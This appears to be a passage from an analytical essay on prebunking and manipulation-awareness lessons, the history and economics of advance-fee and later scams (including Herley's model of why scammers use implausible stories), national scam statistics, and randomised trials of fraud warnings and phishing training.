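The researchers hadn't chosen the coronavirus post in the first experiment to represent one of the techniques, so it can be compared with the other six false posts. Its rating fell by 0.10 points, while theirs fell by an average of about 0.39, a ratio of 0.26. This ratio is close to the lower estimates, but players already rated the coronavirus post 1.88 before the game, so its rating had little room to fall.

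A headline that uses none of the taught techniques may simply be false, rather than manipulative in some other way. Roozenbeek and colleagues therefore call for a more controlled experiment, such as teaching people about conspiracy theories and then testing them on impersonation. Wang and colleagues came closer to this in the study that mixed emotional posts with four kinds of manipulation the video hadn't covered, but they found only weak evidence that the video changed how people engaged with those other posts. The ratio isn't useful here because the video had no clear effect on emotional posts either, so its denominator is close to zero.

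The same difficulty arises in a much larger experiment. Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, tested six short texts on 6,816 people. Each text warned of misleading information and gave people something to help them resist it, such as the scientific consensus on climate change, reasons to trust climate scientists or a reminder to check accuracy. People then read 20 real tweets by opponents of climate action. Without a warning, the tweets made people's feelings about climate action less positive by 0.33 standard deviations. If any of the six texts reduced this effect, it did so by less than 0.20 standard deviations.

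The texts did no better against tweets on their own theme. The text on scientific consensus, for example, gave no clear extra protection against attacks on that consensus. Only the accuracy reminder helped people tell true climate statements from false ones afterwards. It raised the number they got right by 0.36 on average, roughly as much as the tweets had lowered it.

These texts didn't teach people to recognise rhetorical techniques, so their failure is weak evidence about lessons that do. *Prebunking interventions against climate misinformation* (La Selva, Monacis and van der Linden, 2026), a review of 13 articles, found that inoculation as a whole reduced people's susceptibility, but the evidence on lessons that teach techniques was mixed.

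### When suspicion looks like transfer

The office staff who heard a frightening talk about fraud caught 84% of fake emails instead of 69%, but they also rejected 50% of honest emails instead of 31%. Suppose half of the fakes used a trick from the talk, the other half used tricks it didn't mention, and all were equally convincing. The catch rate would then rise by 15 percentage points for both halves. The transfer ratio would be 1, even though the staff were no better at telling fake emails from honest ones.

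A test needs enough honest items to reveal the problem. With 18 fakes and 2 honest emails, the staff's average score would rise from 13.8 to 16.1 out of 20, but with ten of each, it would fall from 13.8 to 13.4. Researchers can avoid rewarding suspicion by scoring honest and fake items separately, but two honest items are still too few. In the first *Bad News* experiment above, one of the two honest posts lost credibility and the other's credibility didn't change significantly, so the result depends heavily on which stories the researchers chose.

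A better transfer ratio would use gains in d′ or in the area under the ROC curve, measured against a varied set of honest items. The frightened staff would then show no gain on either kind of fake, so nobody could mistake their suspicion for transfer.

### Why a lesson might carry over

Manipulation techniques often appear together. In the claims that Guo and colleagues mapped, conspiracy theories appeared with fabricated information and appeals to fear more often than chance would predict. Someone who has learned to recognize only conspiracy theories will therefore often reject a fabrication too, because the same message contains both. This protection lasts only as long as manipulators keep combining the two.

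A lesson could also make people more alert in general, or more determined not to be fooled. Spampatti and colleagues found that five of their six texts increased people's motivation to resist persuasion, by 0.11 to 0.26 standard deviations. An exploratory analysis suggests that most of the texts also protected people's feelings about climate action against the first tweet. Little or none of this protection remained after 20 tweets. Motivation may get people to look for a trick, but they also have to know how to recognize one.

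*Citizens Versus the Internet* argues that inoculation is ineffective against unexpected or novel techniques. People may learn only surface features, such as words like "horrifying", which a manipulator can easily leave out. The small effect on headlines that used none of the taught techniques is weak evidence that some protection does transfer.

Teaching more techniques, an obvious remedy, also makes honest messages look worse. Suppose each technique appears in 10% of honest messages, independently of the others. At least one technique from a list of six will then appear in 47% of honest messages, since 1 − 0.9⁶ is 0.47. With a list of 13, the figure is 75%. Guo and colleagues added their reminder about persuasive wording for this reason. When they gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, the strategies without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from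 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false ones didn't fall. They didn't detect this effect in people.

Some messages use a technique that people have been taught to resist, but for a good cause. O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, studied extreme portrayals of climate change, whose creators may want to spur action. Among 521 people, inoculation increased how manipulative such messages seemed by 0.68 standard deviations. If the portrayals are exaggerated, that is a fair judgement of how they are written. But readers still can't tell from it which of the facts are right, and those who dismiss the whole message also reject the accurate facts.

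### Messages written to avoid the lesson

Suppose the filter company has 1,000 customers, and 100 of them think their tea has improved. Of these, 45 write to the company, along with 5 of the other 900. Only one in ten of all its customers thinks the tea has improved, but the company can truthfully report that nine in ten of those who wrote were pleased. This claim uses none of the six techniques that *Bad News* teaches, and to see why it misleads, a reader has to ask about the customers who didn't write.

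Even if a teacher adds "selective evidence" to the list, recognising it usually takes some knowledge of the subject, because readers can't see what a message has left out. Guo and colleagues do have a group for hidden information, but the language model that coded the claims worked from their text, so it probably missed many omissions. Fact-checkers also have less reason to examine accurate statements, so collections of fact-checked claims may contain too few that are accurate but misleading. Yet van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which subtle forms of media manipulation had a much bigger impact on people's attitudes than the outright falsehoods that fact-checkers had flagged.

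Researchers have hardly run the evasion test on people. The headlines in the second *Bad News* experiment happened to lack the game's techniques, but nobody had written them to get past its players. Guo and colleagues did study an attacker with access to the lesson. They had a language model write 2,000 false claims, some guided by the same map of strategies that the briefing taught. But the attacker used those strategies instead of avoiding them, and the judges were language models simulating people. The guidance raised the claims' average believability from 2.68 to 2.94 out of 7, and briefing the judges more than cancelled the increase.

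The researchers chose not to show people so much deliberately persuasive falsehood. That concern is reasonable and may be one reason such experiments are rare. A smaller experiment could use harmless subjects, such as kettle filters, and tell participants the truth afterwards. Writers, human or machine, would receive the full lesson and try to mislead readers without using any technique it covers. People who had taken the lesson and people who hadn't would then judge these messages alongside honest ones written in the same calm style.

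The transfer ratio in such an experiment could even be negative. Someone who has learned that manipulators use frightening words and fake experts may assume that a sober message without either is honest, and so believe it more readily than someone who never had the lesson. The risk could be greater in conversation with an AI system, where manipulative replies may be mixed with helpful ones. According to *AI Watchdog*, it is still unclear whether prebunking helps people there, because most of the evidence comes from posts and headlines rather than conversations.

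## Advance-fee fraud and the scams that followed it

Fraud shows what can happen when people learn to recognise a trick and swindlers are free to change it. In an *advance-fee fraud*, the victim pays a fee to release a much larger sum that doesn't exist. Swindlers have used versions of this fraud for well over a century.

### From the prisoner's letter to the fake trading account

In the Spanish Prisoner, an advance-fee fraud notorious in the nineteenth century, a stranger wrote that a rich man was in prison in Spain and would share his hidden fortune with anyone who helped pay for his release. After the first payment, new obstacles came up, and each cost more money. By the 1890s, American newspapers were printing warnings about these letters. The warnings described a prisoner in Spain, so a swindler could get around them by changing the country and the reason the money was out of reach.

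In the 1980s people began to get letters by post from supposed Nigerian officials and bankers. USINFO's *Internet Watchdogs Issue Warning about Online Fraud* (2002) reproduces an analysis of them by the Internet Fraud Complaint Center, which the FBI helped to run. The sender claimed to have millions of dollars that had to leave the country, and offered the reader a share, most often 30%, for helping to move the money to a foreign account. The sender then asked for a fee, and kept reporting problems that required more fees until the victim gave up or ran out of money. Swindlers later sent the same letters by fax and email, and kept the details topical. The most common name among the senders was Mariam Abacha, the widow of a Nigerian military ruler who had died in 1998.

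Many recipients saw through the story. The centre had received more than 600 complaints about the letters since May 2000, and only two came from people who had lost money. Most of the others wanted to warn the public. *Nigerian E-mail Scam Still Dupes People*, an InternetNews article, reports about 2,600 complaints and 16 losses for 2001, with the losses totalling about $345,000. These figures don't show how many of the people who replied ended up paying, since most people who deleted the letter never complained, and some victims were probably too ashamed to. An official who worked on the figures thought few people had heard of the fraud even then.

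By May 2011 Google was suggesting "Nigerian scam" to people who typed "Nigeria" into its search box. An honest Nigerian writing to a foreign company probably had to overcome the same association.

Complaints give a rough idea of how far the letter declined. It accounted for 15.5% of the fraud complaints that the centre passed on to investigators in 2001, according to the FBI's *New Report Shows What Internet Scams Cost Americans Most* (2002). In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the category "advance fee" makes up 0.8% of all complaints. The comparison is rough because the two categories don't match and people may no longer bother to report a letter that everyone knows. The FBI still received 7,762 advance-fee complaints in 2025, with losses of $156 million.

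Today's costliest frauds include cryptocurrency investment scams. In a typical case, as the FBI describes it, a stranger makes contact through a text message, an advertisement or a dating app, then moves the conversation to a private messaging service. The victim pays money into a fake trading platform and watches invented profits grow. When they try to withdraw the money, they are told they must first pay taxes and fees. Older scams also demanded a fee to release trapped millions, but here the victim has already seen the supposed fortune on a screen.

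In a romance scam, the scammer poses as a partner and asks for money to solve invented problems. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026), an official Australian report, gives the example of a woman whose new boyfriend said he was working in Saudi Arabia and needed $500 to get his passport back and $2,000 for a plane ticket. She was about to pay when a friend became suspicious and suggested an online questionnaire about romance scams, and the answers persuaded her not to. Someone who knows to delete emails from Nigerian bankers may not see that a boyfriend's request for money to recover his passport is a similar scam.

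Impersonation scams rely more on fear. The caller claims to be from the police, the tax office or a bank. Some fraudsters exploit people's awareness of fraud. In a recovery scam, someone posing as a lawyer or investigator offers to get a victim's stolen money back, and some pretend to work for the FBI's complaint centre. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams in 2025.

### Why a swindler might prefer an implausible story

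Swindlers kept sending the Nigerian letter even though so many people laughed at it. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley, a Microsoft researcher, found that 51% of the emails on a website that collects scam emails named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named some other West African country. He argued that an implausible story saves the swindler time.

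Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence. The swindler therefore has his own classification problem. He wants to pursue only the people who will eventually pay, whom Herley calls viable. A false positive is someone who replies, takes up his time and then backs out.

Let d be the share of people who are viable, G the net gain from a viable person, and C the cost of pursuing someone who doesn't pay. If the swindler pursues a share t of the viable people and a share f of the others, his average profit per person is

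d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C

Pursuing everybody means that t and f are both 1, and this pays only if

d > C / (G + C)

Suppose each reply costs a swindler $20 to pursue and a viable victim hands over $2,000. The swindler breaks even if 1% of the people who reply are viable. If 0.5% are viable, the average reply brings in $10, so he loses $10 on each. If 5% are viable, the average reply brings in $100, so he makes $80 on each.

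The wording of the first email can make that difference. A plausible letter attracts many cautious people who will back out later, while a ridiculous one puts most of them off at the start. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the plausible letter brings in five times as many victims but fifty times as many replies. The last row assumes that automation cuts the cost of a reply to $0.10.

| | Implausible letter | Plausible letter |
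|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 5,000 |
| Victims | 5 | 25 |
| Profit at $20 a reply | $8,000 | −$50,000 |
| Profit at $0.10 a reply | $9,990 | $49,500 |

The plausible letter becomes more profitable once each reply costs the swindler less than about $8. The ridiculous letter would have put off the 20 extra victims. Their scepticism was enough to protect them while replies were expensive, because no swindler could afford to send them a more convincing letter.

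Public awareness can therefore help or hurt the swindler. He loses $2,000 when someone who would have paid learns to refuse, but saves $20 when someone who would have backed out anyway learns to delete the first email. A falling reply rate is poor evidence that the fraud is dying, because it may mean only that the letter has become better at filtering out people who wouldn't pay.

Herley's model also covers swindlers who can rank people by how promising they look. Such a swindler should work down the list until

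(extra share of viable people reached) / (extra share of other people pursued) = (1 − d)/d × C/G

Herley works through a case in which the gain from defrauding someone is nine times the cost of trying, and the swindler ranks a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. If 10% of the population is viable, the most profitable strategy reaches 81.8% of them. If only 1% is viable, it reaches 34% of them. A tenfold fall in the number of viable people therefore cuts the number of victims about 24-fold. By this reasoning, potential victims who learn to refuse also protect some of those who haven't.

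People are also safer when they are vulnerable to different stories. When Herley divided the same viable 1% among 20 separate frauds, each effective only on its own group, swindlers could profitably reach about 2% of those people, down from 34%. This protection would shrink if software could easily find the right story for each person.

Searching for victims is also risky when they are rare. A swindler with $10,000 can make 500 attempts at $20 each. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, Herley calculates a 60% chance that the money runs out before the first success. The swindler also needs successes to learn how to recognize likely victims, so a bad start is hard to recover from. At $0.10 an attempt, the same budget would pay for 100,000 attempts and produce about 100 successes to learn from.

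Herley suggested fighting fraud by adding false positives, so that swindlers waste time on people who will never pay. Australian companies now do this with chatbots. The Commonwealth Bank has deployed thousands of them to keep scammers talking, and a trial by the telephone company TPG has used up seven months of scammers' time. In the example above, if each reply costs the scammer $20 to handle, 400 chatbots replying to the implausible letter would wipe out the profit. If each reply costs $0.10, it would take 99,900 chatbots.

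### What the model leaves unexplained

Herley counted the emails that swindlers sent but had no data on which ones succeeded. The Cognition and Culture blog post *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* calls this perhaps the weakest point of his proposal. Beginners may have sent most of the Nigerian emails and earned almost nothing, while a few skilled swindlers did better with other stories.

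The post also offers simpler reasons why the format has persisted. Friends and relatives copied successful swindlers in Nigeria. A Nigerian who pretends to be Romanian has to produce Romanian documents and perhaps a Romanian bank account, while one who says he is in Nigeria can receive a suspicious investor in a real government office. Nigeria was also known abroad for oil wealth and corruption, which suited the story.

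The post proposes checking whether many swindlers from elsewhere falsely claimed to be in Nigeria. The American analysis of 2002 found letters from Canada and Britain that referred to Nigerian institutions, but concluded that these frauds were based in Nigeria too. That finding fits imitation at least as well as it fits Herley's filter explanation. Swindlers were also naming Nigeria in the 1980s, long before the name could have warned many readers off, which poses a problem for Herley's explanation.

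The filter could still explain why the format lasted. If crude letters make more money because they waste less of the swindlers' time, and swindlers copy whoever is making money, the letters will spread even if no swindler understands why they work. But showing that crude letters were more profitable would require records of replies, hours and payments, and nobody has published such records.

### Number of cases and loss per case

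Australians reported losing A$1.8 billion to scams in 2021 and A$3.1 billion in 2022. Reported losses then fell by about a third, to A$2.03 billion in 2024, before rising to A$2.18 billion in 2025. The 2025 total was 29.7% below the 2022 peak, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Continued action critical to combat fraud*.

The number of reports fell by 2.7% in 2025, but the number that included a loss rose faster than the total amount lost, so the average loss fell slightly. The official table shows that investment losses fell by 11.4% and romance losses by 10.8%, while losses outside the five largest categories rose by half, to A$872 million. These figures contradict *Scams getting worse where new protections won't apply*, by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, which attributes the rise in losses mainly to investment scams.

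A few large cases can distort total losses, as they did in Singapore in 2024. The Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025) reports that losses rose by 70.6% that year, while the number of cases rose by only 10.6%. Four cases accounted for S$237.9 million, about half of the increase in losses. The table combines that report with the police force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* and *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The median losses for 2024 and 2025 come from its *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026).

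| Singapore | Cases | Total lost | Average per case | Median per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 51,501 | S$1,112m | S$21,600 | S$1,389 |
| 2025 | 37,308 | S$913m | S$24,500 | S$1,644 |
| January–June 2025 | 19,644 | S$500m | S$25,500 | S$1,682 |
| January–June 2026 | 16,821 | S$411m | S$24,400 | S$1,350 |

In 2025 Singapore had far fewer cases, but the typical case cost more. In the first half of 2026, both the number of cases and the loss per case were lower than a year earlier.

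In the United States, losses reported to the FBI's centre rose from $6.9 billion in 2021 to $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025. These totals cover all internet crime, though fraud accounts for most of the money. Losses per complaint show that the recent growth in the scams that followed the Nigerian letter came mostly from more cases.

| United States | Complaints, 2023 | Complaints, 2025 | Loss per complaint, 2023 | Loss per complaint, 2025 |
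|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance fee | 8,045 | 7,762 | $16,700 | $20,100 |
| Romance | 17,823 | 23,159 | $36,600 | $40,100 |
| Investment | 39,570 | 72,984 | $115,500 | $118,500 |
| Government impersonation | 14,190 | 32,424 | $27,800 | $24,600 |

Complaints about advance-fee fraud, the oldest type, hardly changed, while complaints about investment scams nearly doubled and those about people posing as officials more than doubled. These figures leave out victims who never reported their losses.

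### Awareness and its rivals

The ways scammers reached people in Australia changed sharply in 2025. Reports of scam texts to Scamwatch, the government's reporting service, fell from 77,365 to 29,058. Losses that began with a phone call fell from A$107.2 million to A$72.5 million, while losses that began online, such as on social media or a website, rose from A$130.1 million to A$158.5 million. It looks as though scams moved from texts and calls to the internet, but Scamwatch records only about an eighth of national losses, and nobody has shown that the same gangs switched.

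Telephone companies reported blocking 493 million scam calls and 154 million scam texts in 2025, under an industry code that began with calls in 2020. Blocked messages never reach people, so blocking can explain a fall in reports without any change in people's judgement. Tired users may also have stopped reporting texts. Losses from texts rose by more than a quarter even as reports dwindled, which suggests that the public had not become good at spotting them.

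A new Australian law, the Scams Prevention Framework, will impose duties on banks, telephone companies and digital platforms. Parliament passed it in February 2025, but as of March 2026 the government had not applied it to any industry, so it can't explain the shift. CHOICE objects that the planned rules leave out email services, dating apps and online marketplaces, so the rules may push scammers further in the direction they are already going.

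In 2025, two rounds of television advertising about scams each reached more than four million Australians, yet losses rose that year. *Wrong direction*, a statement by the Australian legal centre Consumer Action, takes this as a sign that only much greater industry spending on prevention will work. But losses might have risen more without the advertising. People aged 65 and over lost 10.9% less to scams than in 2024, while losses rose in every age group under 55. Older people may have learned more from the warnings or benefited more from call blocking.

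Changes in reporting account for part of the Australian increase. About a quarter of it came through the securities regulator, which had simplified its online form and received many reports from overseas victims of a single scheme. Most of the extra reports with a loss came from a data exchange run by the financial industry. In 2025, the exchange stopped disclosing which banks contribute. If more banks joined, the number of victims could appear to rise when it hadn't.

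Singapore's police credit several measures for the fall in scam cases, including public education, but emphasize the safeguards that large online services must adopt. Cases involving these services fell by 14.1% in the first half of 2026, slightly less than the 14.4% fall in scam cases overall. Cases rose by 17.1% on one of the services, the marketplace Carousell, partly because of fraudulent sales of Pokémon cards.

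Better bank security also doesn't stop people from sending money themselves. Victims made the transfer in 80.8% of Singapore's scam cases in the first half of 2026, up from 78.8% a year earlier. Some now hand over cash or valuables in person, where a bank can't block the payment. The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026) reports that victims were giving gold bars to scammers, and that official-impersonation cases more than doubled in 2025 even as total cases fell. The FBI counted about 725 complaints about gold couriers in 2025, with an average loss of some $430,000.

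New payment systems also made it easier for scammers to take large sums. Cryptocurrency transfers are fast and hard to reverse. Americans reported losing $8.6 billion to investment fraud in 2025, including $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency schemes. Australia had about 20 cryptocurrency cash machines in 2019 and more than 2,000 in 2026. When police in Tasmania looked into the state's 15 biggest users of these machines, they found that all 15 were scam victims.

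Awareness may well have contributed to some of these declines, but national totals can't separate its effect from other causes, since none of these countries withheld its campaign from a random part of the population. Randomised trials of warnings and training can isolate what people learn. The harm fraud does to honest callers is clearer. Singapore's main banks now send customers an app notification when phoning them, because customers can't otherwise tell the bank from an impostor.

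### What AI has changed so far

In 2025, 22,364 people who complained to the FBI mentioned AI, and they lost $893 million. They made 2.2% of all complaints and had 4.3% of all losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million. The FBI describes fraudsters using AI to generate thousands of conversations, each different, and to clone the voices of celebrities and relatives.

These figures depend on victims noticing the AI, and the FBI thinks many don't, so the true share is probably higher. People may also blame AI for a voice or text that a human produced. The FBI published no comparable totals for earlier years, so the figures can't show a trend.

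Complaints that mentioned AI involved larger average losses for investment scams ($145,000, compared with $118,500 for all investment scams) but smaller ones for romance scams ($30,400, compared with $40,100 for all romance scams). If AI mainly lets fraudsters approach more people, it would increase the number of victims rather than the loss per victim.

Herley's model depends on the cost of pursuing a reply, which none of these official reports measures, so the $0.10 in the example is hypothetical. Chatbots can write messages for far less than a person's wages, but a fraudster still has to pay for accounts, fake websites and ways of moving the money.

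Plausible stories could have become profitable without AI. The FBI reports that criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run many investment scams with forced labour. Like AI, forced labour makes long conversations cheap. Larger gains from each victim could also make these stories profitable. If a victim yields $118,500 instead of $2,000, a fraudster can spend up to $592 on each reply and still break even when only 0.5% of repliers are viable. That would pay a person for weeks of friendly conversation.

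The timing also suggests that AI is not the main cause of the rise in American losses. Losses grew by about half from 2021 to 2022, before chatbots such as ChatGPT were widely available, and then by 21% to 33% a year. Singapore's losses fell through 2025 and the first half of 2026, even though fraudsters there had access to the same tools.

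## Trials of fraud warnings and phishing training

Researchers have tested fraud warnings and lessons by giving them to some people and not to others. The warnings and lessons range from a single message on a bank's website to a game in which people practise dealing with swindlers. Some trials also checked whether people became warier of honest messages.

### A warning to every customer over 40

In September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord warned customers over 40 through its online banking portal that criminals were phoning customers and posing as officials or the police. The bank told customers to hang up and call it if anyone asked for their login code. Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024), in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, compared fraud among customers who did and didn't get the message in the six months before and after it. They also compared customers on either side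 of the age limit, and found no effect with either method.

The warning suited the threat, since 149 of the 247 frauds in the data took place by phone. But 247 cases are too few to detect a modest benefit. The paper's main estimates also look wrong. They put every customer's probability of fraud at almost 100%, apparently because of an error in the weights meant to correct for how the researchers drew their sample. A version without the weights looks more plausible and also shows no significant effect, though its margin of error includes a fall in fraud of about a fifth.

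Nobody knows how many customers read the bank's message. One of the bank's fraud specialists also found it odd for a bank to tell people not to trust callers who say they are from the bank. The customers most likely to follow such advice may be those who trust the bank most, and impostors exploit that same trust.

### Tips for spotting a scam

Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023), in *Can you spot a scam?*, tested the sort of tips that Kenyan banks and telephone companies give their customers. They showed 1,000 people twelve real text messages, eight scams and four genuine, and asked which were which. Halfway through, a random half of the participants spent about a minute reading the tips, which warned of spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for PINs or passwords.

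People who had read the tips caught 8 percentage points more of the scams but recognised 9 points fewer of the genuine messages. When the researchers paid for correct answers, the tips still raised the first figure by 8 points and lowered the second by 7. Adding the unpaid effects to the results of people who got neither tips nor payment gives rough values for discrimination (d′) and response bias (c):

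| | Scams caught | Genuine messages rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tips | 69% | 29% | 1.05 | 0.03 |
| With tips | 77% | 38% | 1.04 | −0.22 |

So the tips made people more suspicious but no better at telling scams from genuine messages. The share of correct answers rose by a statistically insignificant 2 percentage points, and even that rise occurred because the test had twice as many scams as genuine messages.

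The tips also raised people's confidence in their answers by 0.12 points on a five-point scale. That could be dangerous if confident people stop asking others for advice, although some evidence suggested that the people whose confidence grew most had also improved.

Much of the damage came from honest companies writing messages with features that the tips warned about. Two of the four genuine messages had such a feature, and people who had read the tips were more likely to reject those two but no more likely to reject the others. Kubilay and colleagues were surprised to find shortened links, capital letters and urgent wording in several official messages from banks and from Safaricom, Kenya's main mobile money provider. The tips also helped people catch the one scam that had none of the listed features, which suggests that they raised some general suspicion as well, though a single message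 is weak evidence for that.

### Lessons and reminders

A lesson can explain how a fraud works instead of listing its signs. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) gave two-thirds of their 1,976 American participants a short lesson on investment fraud, as either a three-minute video or a text. The lesson covered five techniques: promising enormous returns, posing as an expert, claiming that many similar people have already invested, hurrying the buyer, and offering a gift to make the buyer feel obligated.

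Everyone then read two fraudulent investment offers adapted from real ones and an honest offer from a large brokerage firm, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest. Three months later, half of those who had taken the lesson got it again in the other format as a reminder. After six months, the researchers tested everyone again with the old offers and some new ones.

| Average interest in investing | Fraudulent offers | Honest offers |
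|---|---|---|
| Immediately, no lesson | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Immediately, after a lesson | 3.0–3.2 | 4.5–4.8 |
| Six months later, no lesson | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Six months later, one lesson | 5.6–5.7 | 4.5–4.8 |
| Six months later, lesson and reminder | 5.2 | 4.6 |

At first the lesson reduced interest in the fraudulent offers far more than in the honest one, so people had learned more than general caution. After six months, only people who had received the reminder were still less interested in the frauds than those who had never had a lesson. The groups no longer differed significantly in their interest in honest offers.

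Burke and colleagues conclude that the effect can last if people get reminders. But the reminded group took the second test three months after their latest lesson, while the others took it six months after theirs. If every lesson lowered interest in fraudulent offers by 2.3 points, and this effect halved every month and a half, it would be about 0.6 points after three months and 0.14 after six. The observed differences were 0.6 points with the reminder and 0.1 to 0.2 without it. The reminder may therefore have helped only because it was more recent. If so, its effect would soon have disappeared too. At that rate of decay, a full lesson every three months would keep average protection at 54% of its initial strength.

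After six months, almost all of the benefit was among people who scored higher on tests of reasoning and financial knowledge. In the lowest third on reasoning, people who had read only the text rated their risk of losing money on the fraudulent offers lower than those who had no lesson did. Even those who had the reminder still found the frauds more attractive than the honest investments (5.2 against 4.6).

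These investments were hypothetical, but a trial with the US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates crimes committed by mail, counted real payments. Postal inspectors can detain envelopes sent to addresses that swindlers use. Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, used the return addresses on such envelopes to find people who had recently sent money to a fake lottery, psychic or similar scheme.

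Many of these people had been paying for years. Langton and colleagues also analysed customer databases that inspectors had seized from four such schemes, covering 1.4 million victims and 11.9 million payments. Some 62% of the victims had paid more than once. The average gap between a person's first and second payments was 201 days, but by the twenty-first payment it had shrunk to 20 days. Part of this decrease is due to selection, because only frequent payers reach a twenty-first payment. Still, losing money had not taught them to stop. Payments were usually only $20 to $40, and someone who still expects the prize may not see the payment as a loss.

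The trial randomly assigned 2,253 of these victims' addresses to three groups. The first got nothing, the second got a letter telling them they had paid a scam and explaining how to spot others, and the third got the letter followed by further mailings two weeks apart. Over the next four months, inspectors intercepted new payments from 28.6% of the first group, 26.2% of the second and 23.5% of the third. *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports that a difference as large as that between the first and third groups would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

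DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024) report in *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization* that the repeated mailings cut repeat victimization by 22.4%. That figure matches the fall in the number of people who paid again, from 219 to 170, but the group that got the repeated mailings was also smaller (724 addresses against 766). Adjusted for group size, the reduction is 17.9%, which is the figure in the official report.

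The mailings seem to have done little for the victims who paid most often. Among the long-term victims, the share who paid exactly once during the four months fell from 17.7% to 11.7%, while the share who paid three or more times barely changed (9.1% against 8.7%). In the seized databases, the 9% of victims with more than 20 payments supplied 62% of the money, so a campaign that mainly stops occasional payments may save much less than 18% of the losses.

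The effect may also be short-lived. Monitoring ended in July, less than three months after the final reminder was mailed in early May. The trial didn't record whether people stopped answering honest letters, such as appeals from real charities.

### Practising what to do

Someone may know that they should never give out their PIN and still do it when a caller says their account is about to close. Bird and Mazer (2026), in *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud*, therefore tested a game that lets people practise their response. It is an audio story for any basic phone, in which Sarah and Robert, a couple with a small business, face a series of scams, such as a caller who asks for their PIN or tells them they have won a prize. According to IPA's *How Interactive Storytelling is Protecting Ugandans from Mobile Money Fraud*, the player chooses how to respond at critical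 moments, and the story changes with those choices.

The game teaches a routine called stop–check–act. Suppose a man phones, says he works for the mobile money company and asks for a PIN to unblock the account. The player learns to stop rather than answer under pressure, and then to check the story through a trusted channel, such as the company's usual number. The player then acts on the result by refusing the request, ending the contact or reporting it.

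The trial covered 27,162 mobile money users in Uganda. Six to nine months later, those trained with the game were losing 20% less money to fraud. IPA's earlier account, *Can Interactive Mobile Phone Games Help Consumers Detect and Prevent Fraud*, reports that the share of users who lost money to fraud fell by 1.4 percentage points to 5.7%, also a drop of about 20%. So the savings may have come mostly from fewer people falling for scams, rather than from each victim losing less. Complaints to Uganda's regulator, which don't depend on people's memory, rose by 0.36 percentage points from 0.7%.

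Text messages about fraud had no significant effect on untrained people's knowledge, attitudes and practices. Among people who got the messages, only those with training filed more complaints. Bird and Mazer conclude that reminders prompt people to use skills they already have but can't teach them new ones.

That conclusion is plausible, but the trial doesn't separate the effect of practice from the effects of everything else the trained group received. According to IPA, the research organisation that helped run the trial, the trained group got seven text messages, while the untrained people who got any received only two. Half of the trained group also got six extra audio messages, and players earned about 27 US cents for completing each of the two levels. A fairer test of practice would give the comparison group an equally long audio lesson, with the same payments and reminders but no decisions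 to make. Bird and Mazer's summary also gives no margin of error for the 20%.

A procedure might still outlast knowledge of particular scams. Warning signs describe what swindlers do now, and swindlers can correct their spelling or stop using shortened links. Phoning the company on its usual number works against any story about the account, even one the customer has never heard and can't tell from the truth. A single routine is also easier to remember than a long list.

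Checking also reduces the cost of suspicion, because an honest message gets a delayed answer instead of none. Let p be the chance that a message is fraudulent, L the loss from obeying a fraudulent one, B the benefit of obeying an honest one, and k the cost of checking. If the check always gives the right answer, it beats obeying at once when p × L is greater than k, and it beats ignoring the message when (1 − p) × B is greater than k. It is therefore worth checking whenever

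k/L < p < 1 − k/B

The average loss to fraud in Uganda is about $22. If an honest message is worth $2 to a customer and checking it takes 10 cents' worth of their time, they should check whenever the chance of fraud is between about 0.5% and 95%, a range so wide that they hardly need to be good at spotting scams.

The calculation depends on people having a trustworthy way to check. A customer who calls the number in a fraudulent message reaches the swindler, and someone with an online boyfriend they have never met may have nobody independent to ask. People also have to remember to stop and check, which swindlers can make harder by keeping them on the phone.

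### Phishing tests at a hospital

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks the link. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed such a programme at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian medical centre. In 2023, each of its 19,789 employees received one fake email a month for eight months, drawn from a set of ten. Four-fifths of the employees were in groups that saw one of four kinds of lesson after clicking. The lesson was either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and either general or adapted to that email. The remaining fifth saw only an error page.

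Across the ten emails, the groups with lessons clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average than the group without. The difference between emails was far larger, as the least successful fooled 1.8% of its recipients and the most successful fooled 30.8%. The table shows six of the ten emails, with the four training groups averaged.

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, no lessons | Clicked, lessons |
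|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Employees in a training group who got the vacation policy email were nearly three times as likely to click as untrained employees who got the building evacuation email. The two least successful emails were account alerts, a familiar phishing story that staff may already have learned to distrust. But the theme alone doesn't decide the result, since an email about enrolling for benefits, which also posed as ordinary news about working conditions, fooled only 7.6%.

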